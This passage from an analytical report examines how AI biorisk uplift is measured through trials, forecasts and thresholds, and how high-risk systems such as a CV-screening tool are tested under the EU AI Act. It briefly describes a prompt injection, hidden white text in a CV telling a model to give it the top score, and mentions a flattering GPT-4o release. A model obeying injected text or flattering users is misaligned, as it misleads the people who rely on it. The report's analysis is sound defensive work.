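| Proxy | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge tests | A cheap check of every new model | Lack of knowledge is what stops attackers |
| Expert troubleshooting tests | A comparison with specialists on practical problems | A novice could ask the right questions and carry out the answers |
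| Trials with novices | A measurement of what people achieve with the model | The participants, tasks and time available resemble a real attacker's |
| Expert forecasts | An estimate of the harm, including attackers' intentions and society's defences | Experts can judge events that have never happened |

Written tests have the same problems of construct validity as general safety benchmarks. Troubleshooting tests are more demanding, but models have overtaken people on these too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Until then, developers could argue that their models knew less than experts and so were unlikely to help an attacker much. They can't argue this about a model with a high score, but the score doesn't show that the model would help a novice in practice.

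*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review from a few months earlier, had found that existing studies were often speculative and limited in their methods, and saw no immediate risk from the models of the time. Better tests have appeared since. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because figures chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. But they still test the model on its own.

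### Novices on computer-based tasks

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether a model helps people complete a task. Uplift is the difference in success rate between a group with AI and a group without it. If 17% of the group with AI succeeds and 5% of the group without it does, the uplift is 12 percentage points.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI for some and not for others. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

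AI raised accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although a limit of 30 minutes per question may have put the experts at a disadvantage. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. AI made no clear difference on one set of problems, for which the groups with and without AI had both received the key scientific paper. This suggests that uplift depends partly on what the comparison group already has. The result may also depend on who took part, since the same ten people answered all the written questions.

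### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest trial of practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

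The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results were more favourable to AI. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

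### What a null result can't exclude

For two groups of n people who each succeed with probability p, the 95% interval on the difference is roughly

± 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With 75 people per group and a success rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 75), or about ± 7 percentage points. So even if both groups did equally well in the trial, the true success rate with AI could be 12%, more than double the rate without it. The actual results give an interval from about −9 to +6 points. The formula is only approximate when so few people succeed. The published interval for the ratio of the success rates includes a 2.6-fold increase.

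Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

It would take about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 5% to 10%, in the share who finish. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, so one with groups this large would cost about $11 million if costs rose in proportion. Measuring intermediate steps is cheaper because more people complete them, but this relies on the assumption that people who get further would eventually finish.

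### Why the two trials point in different directions

Both trials used models from about the same period, so the difference must come mainly from what they measured. A novice can succeed at a computer-based task by copying a correct answer, but in a laboratory the novice also has to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong and complete several tasks.

AI's help with individual tasks can also be hard to detect in the overall success rate. If AI raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. The Active Site trial would probably have missed an effect of that size.

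*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view, which many people took from the trial, that hands-on skill was the main barrier. The researchers went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but they found that only 29 had used a plan that could work. The other plans were often wrong because the models had given bad advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with a good plan.

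Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about current models, such as the two announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). There seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size that used models from 2026.

Trials may always lag behind new models. Developers released four leading models while this one was running, according to a METR account written by a co-author of the trial. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts it consulted also saw testing falling behind what models can do. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with faster tests of each model in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for copies of an open-weight model that people have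 already downloaded.

### What experts forecast

Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how many people want to cause an epidemic or how many of them the police would stop. So researchers ask experts to estimate the overall risk, a method called expert elicitation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

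In a later survey, the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%, further from the actual results than people chosen for their forecasting record, though only 17 virologists took part. Experts had thus underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. These errors are a reason to be cautious about their forecasts of epidemics, which take longer to check.

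The median forecast in this survey for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had already reached the level that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels weren't the same, so they may have disagreed. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the respondents learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because a lack of skill isn't the only thing that stops attackers.

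### Quantitative risk models

A risk model breaks the forecast into parts, so that people can see where they disagree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a simple version:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Tests and trials can inform the first factor, but experts have to estimate most of the others. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear engineers also have records of how often pumps and valves fail.

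*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a more detailed model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its six inputs include how many people have the necessary skills, how many of them would try, and how many people an epidemic would kill. In the AI scenario, a future system helps with planning and gives a further 10% of science graduates a dangerous laboratory skill, and nobody adds safeguards. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% intervals.

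| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The expected deaths are averages over many possible years. In Righetti's AI scenario, about 99 years out of 100 have no epidemic from this cause, and the remaining year could have millions of deaths.

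The upper bound of Righetti's interval for the probability is at least 70 times the lower bound, both with and without AI. Multiplying uncertain numbers easily produces such a wide range. If a model multiplies five independent numbers that could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12 in either direction, which makes its upper bound about 140 times its lower bound.

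The two sets of medians agree better, and both increase roughly sixfold or sevenfold. But much of this increase comes from the assumption about science graduates, and the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures, which may have influenced their own.

A trial can test that assumption. The Active Site trial used simpler tasks and mostly undergraduates, but the upper end of its interval was about 6 percentage points of uplift, so mid-2025 models had probably not reached Righetti's 10 points.

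### Thresholds and safeguards

Developers use this evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first but not the second. It released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

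A developer may also act before it knows that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to this decision, and note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. Trials that small could miss even a large effect.

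The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show why precaution can make sense without proof that a model is dangerous. If AI enabled half of non-experts to do dangerous laboratory work, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. With protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the figure was 0.4%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the difference of 0.85 percentage points comes to 850 expected deaths a year. Even if the chance that AI had this capability were only one in ten, the two measures together would prevent an average of 85 deaths a year. The calculation is only as reliable as the forecasts it uses.

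Precaution also has drawbacks, mainly for legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% two months later, while still blocking sensitive work in fields such as virology. A company can count blocked requests and hear from annoyed scientists, but it can't count the attacks it prevented. Over time, this could push companies towards weaker safeguards, even if each change is reasonable.

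Monitoring after release doesn't solve this problem. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. These cases deserve investigation, but they don't show how often harm occurs, because the number found depends on how hard the company looked and a scientist's intentions are difficult to judge from a chat.

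### Judgement presented as measurement

Critics object that threshold decisions look more scientific than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, calls such assessments "a function of vibes". In one exercise with expert teams, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but most participants said they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without the model. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to that threshold among the year's changes.

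Defenders of these methods can reply that someone has to decide whether to release a model, and that written estimates are easier to criticise than unwritten ones. Parry and colleagues could show that experts were wrong about the laboratory trial only because the experts had given numerical estimates. A fixed numerical threshold could also have been misleading. If a developer had promised in 2024 to treat a model as dangerous once it beat most virologists on a test, o3 would have met that threshold months before a trial found no clear uplift in the laboratory.

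The reply justifies using judgement, but it doesn't excuse a developer from stating which result would lead it to tighten safeguards. A developer could announce before a trial that it will tighten them if the upper end of the interval for uplift exceeds, say, 10 percentage points. Small trials produce wider intervals and would be more likely to trigger the tighter safeguards, so a developer that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to pay for a larger trial.

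## Compliance testing under the EU AI Act

Developers of the leading AI models mostly decide for themselves which test result would make a model too dangerous to release. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to test them against thresholds, but it lets the companies choose most of those thresholds.

High-risk systems include certain tools for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. Providers of hiring tools originally had to meet the Act's requirements from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and amended the Act, moving the deadline to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as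 medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028.

Suppose a company plans to launch a CV-screening tool in January 2028 for employers in several EU countries. The tool scores applications for accounting jobs and shortlists the applicants with the highest scores.

### Declaring a level of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It doesn't specify any metrics or minimum levels, but providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This duty is weak because it has no deadline and providers don't have to use the resulting benchmarks.

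The company needs ground truth before it can declare anything, so it asks experienced recruiters to read 1,000 CVs. The recruiters judge 200 of the applicants to be qualified. The tool then shortlists 200 applicants from the same 1,000.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Rejected | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 880 of the 1,000 applicants, so the company can declare an accuracy of 88%, although a tool that rejected everyone would be 80% accurate. The company could also declare that the tool finds 70% of qualified applicants, which sounds less impressive. Article 15 allows either figure, but both are based on the recruiters' opinion, which is only a proxy for how well the chosen applicants would do the job.

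Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. An employer could learn from this that the tool does badly with CVs translated from another language. But the employer still couldn't compare the tool with a rival whose declared accuracy is 92%, since its provider may have tested it on easier CVs.

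Robustness is even less settled. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets both terms as resilience against disruptions to performance. This clarifies the concept, but the company still has to decide which disruptions to test (scanned pages, unusual layouts, spelling mistakes) and how much the tool's performance may drop.

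### Thresholds set by the provider

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also use data from monitoring after the sale. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who makes that judgment. For most stand-alone systems it will be the provider, because only the biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor.

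Before selling a system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Setting these in advance is good practice, as it is for banks. But the article doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. A sensible reading is that the provider should allow for the test's uncertainty.

Suppose the company decides in advance that the tool must find at least 65% of qualified applicants, with 95% confidence. The tool found 140 of 200, or 70%, which would pass if the company ignored the uncertainty. But the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%, so the company can't rule out that the true rate is below 65%. If it tests the tool on 800 qualified applicants and again gets 70%, the interval narrows to about 67–73% and the tool passes.

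The company could also have set the threshold at 50% and passed easily. An authority might object that 50% isn't appropriate, but it would have to argue for another number with no agreed benchmark to support it. This lets companies do what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking.

### Testing for bias and attacks

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take measures against them. It doesn't prescribe a metric such as New York's impact ratio. The provider could compare selection rates, error rates or positive predictive values, and these metrics can conflict.

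Measuring bias also requires data that companies often lack or may not use. EU law restricts the processing of sensitive personal data such as ethnicity and health. A new Article 4a in the Omnibus lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. An employer could therefore check its own shortlists for bias. Whoever uses the sensitive data must protect it, keep it from third parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. These privacy rules are reasonable, but they make continuous testing harder. If an update brings the bias back a year later, the company may have to collect the data again.

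The tool also needs security tests. If it contains a language model, an applicant could try a prompt injection, such as white text on a white background that tells the model to give the CV the top score. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, has a clause on threats to generative models. The draft also covers what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge, when to test again, and acceptance criteria. According to the draft, its measures can't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

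### Monitoring after the sale

*Article 72*, again in the Commission's edition, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the risks. Article 12 supports this by requiring that systems can log relevant events automatically.

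The company can follow much the same monitoring loop as a bank, but employers can't tell it how the applicants they rejected would have done. It could have recruiters read a random sample of 500 CVs every three months. If 100 of those applicants are qualified, the margin of error on the share of them that the tool finds is about 9 percentage points, so the company would usually miss a fall from 70% to 65%. Cutting the margin to 3 points would require about 4,500 CVs. Article 72 doesn't specify a sample size or frequency, so the company could choose either sample size.

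The company would create another risk by retraining the tool on the employers' hiring decisions. Employers mostly hire people whom the tool has shortlisted, so the tool would learn to repeat the patterns in its own shortlists. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after the sale to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

The provider must write down its approach in a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for these plans through an implementing act, which is binding. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. The template is voluntary under the Omnibus, on the grounds that providers need the flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation.

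Flexibility makes sense because CV-screening tools and X-ray systems need very different monitoring. But two makers of CV-screening tools can report different measures, so nobody may be able to tell which tool is deteriorating. A short list of compulsory figures, such as the number of people assessed and the size of each test sample, would still have left makers plenty of freedom to choose what else to report.

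### Reporting serious incidents

*Article 73* in the same edition requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one.

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report, after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
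| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

For the CV tool, the relevant kind of incident is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination. Suppose an update in March 2028 makes the tool penalise career gaps, and the share of women it shortlists falls from 20% to 14%. An employer with 50 female applicants a month would shortlist about seven of them instead of ten, which could easily be chance. The company has 40 such customers, and across all of them the monthly number would fall from about 400 to 280, which chance can't plausibly explain. So the company can detect the problem much sooner than any of its customers can, if they record applicants' sex and share the totals.

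If the company discovers this on 10 April, it must report it by 25 April, or possibly by 12 April if the harm across several countries counts as a widespread infringement. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the company built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the report generally goes to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

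The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that also holds providers accountable. The Commission published the draft for consultation in late September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), although the Act had required guidance by 2 August. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about when an incident is serious enough to report. With the CV tool, it's unclear whether wrongly rejecting one woman would be enough or there would have to be a pattern.

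The number of reports will also be hard to interpret. A company that never compares its system's results for men and women won't become aware of discrimination and will have nothing to report, though it may be breaching its monitoring duty. Article 73 doesn't require the provider to state how many people the system has assessed, so incident reports alone can't provide a rate. The crash reports that US regulators collect have the same limitation because they don't include mileage.

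The start date of these two duties isn't entirely clear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections contain the rules on which systems are high-risk and the requirements that providers have to monitor against. The two articles will therefore probably have little practical effect on hiring tools before December 2027.

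### Harmonised standards

The European Commission usually asks the European standards organisations to turn vague legal requirements into technical standards that engineers can follow. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint committee writes the drafts, and national standards bodies comment on them. Once a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

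Providers don't have to follow a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, but those who do are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, the burden is then on the authorities to prove that the product doesn't comply. The Commission also says that companies can't simply use ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management, because its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires.

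So far the Commission has cited one of the new standards, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The table also includes entries from the standards bodies, including those in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

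| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft open for comments from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, Parts 1–3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias and datasets | prEN 18283 and 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
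| Accuracy and robustness | EN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 | New projects since August 2026 |

EN 18286, the first standard, supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system with procedures for developing, testing and documenting their products. The CV company can use the standard to show that it manages its testing properly, but not that finding 70% of qualified applicants is enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration, at least for measurement.

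### The missing standards for accuracy and robustness

Accuracy and robustness, the two subjects closest to measurement, are the furthest behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the register of the German standards body DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness.

DIN gives no reason for the separate projects, but they look like the result of a reorganisation. The committee began Part 2 of the same standard in September 2025, and DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes a standard on transparency. Luxembourg's list from July also calls Part 2 "Transparency" and has no general standard for accuracy or robustness. The committee therefore seems to have given Part 2 to transparency and started accuracy and robustness again as Parts 4 and 5. It isn't known whether this was just a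 change of numbering or the drafters couldn't agree on how to measure accuracy.

DIN dates its edition of the Part 2 draft January 2027, 16 months after the project began. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its draft will appear in December 2027, the month the duties for hiring tools begin. The committee would still have to collect comments and revise the text, and the Commission would have to review it. Some of the work may go faster because European standards can adopt international ones. Luxembourg's list includes two such projects that could be relevant to a CV tool, one on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems and another on evaluating language processing.

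The new deadlines are fixed dates, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. The Commission can write "common specifications" to fill a gap in the standards, but it would face the same technical questions as the committee.

### The dispute over the delay

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The stated reason for the delay was that standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The law firm Cooley notes that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. A small company in that position may spend a lot on tests only to learn later that it should have used different ones.

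The best argument against the delay is that much of the Act doesn't depend on a standard. The CV company can already write down its thresholds, test for bias, keep logs and look for harm. It can notice that an update has cut the number of women on its shortlists by a third without knowing the ideal error rate. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties on accuracy and robustness and kept the others on schedule.

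The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market by the deadline only if the provider significantly changes its design afterward. If the CV company launches in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it can keep selling the same tool without meeting the requirements. The exemption could last for years, depending on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

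Critics can also object to rushing the standards. The cybersecurity draft went out for comments more than eight months after its due date, and the planned publication date leaves another eight months to collect comments from standards bodies in 34 countries, resolve disagreements and finish the text. A committee in a hurry may settle a dispute over a metric by requiring the provider to document its choice. If the Commission cited an accuracy standard like that, a provider could be presumed compliant because it had documented its choice well, and an authority would have to prove that the accuracy was inappropriate. A weak standard could in that respect be worse than none. The Commission's review is meant to prevent this, but the Commission is also under pressure to have standards ready on time.

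### Process standards and numerical thresholds

As a process standard, EN 18286 sets out how a company should manage its work without specifying a result. It applies to every sector, so makers of CV tools and exam-marking systems can both use it, and it doesn't go out of date whenever the technology improves. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports the view of ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped to develop the standard, that it turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify.

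Good processes can prevent failures. For example, a rule that someone senior must answer testers' warnings in writing might have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. But checking a company's processes doesn't show whether its AI works well. An auditor could find every required document in place at a company whose CV tool misses most qualified applicants.

A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, but hard to choose even for a single use. Suppose the law required every CV-screening tool to find at least 80% of qualified applicants. An employer with ten interview places and 60 qualified applicants could never meet this, because even a perfect shortlist would contain only ten of the 60, or 17%. That employer should care about how many of the ten are qualified, while an employer that struggles to find accountants should care more about not missing any qualified applicants.

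The number also means little without a fixed test. The same tool might find 95% of qualified applicants when the CVs are clear-cut and 70% when they aren't, so a company could meet the threshold by choosing easy CVs. Enforceable thresholds therefore require common test sets, which the Commission is supposed to encourage under Article 15.

A better accuracy standard would specify how to measure accuracy and leave most of the required levels open. For hiring tools, it could require providers to report the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists and the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, with confidence intervals and a minimum sample size. It could also require a comparison with human recruiters on the same CVs. Regulators could then set minimum levels for particular uses once they had comparable results from several products. The method would have to differ between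 uses such as hiring and exam marking, so the committee would have to write several versions or leave the details to specialists in each field.
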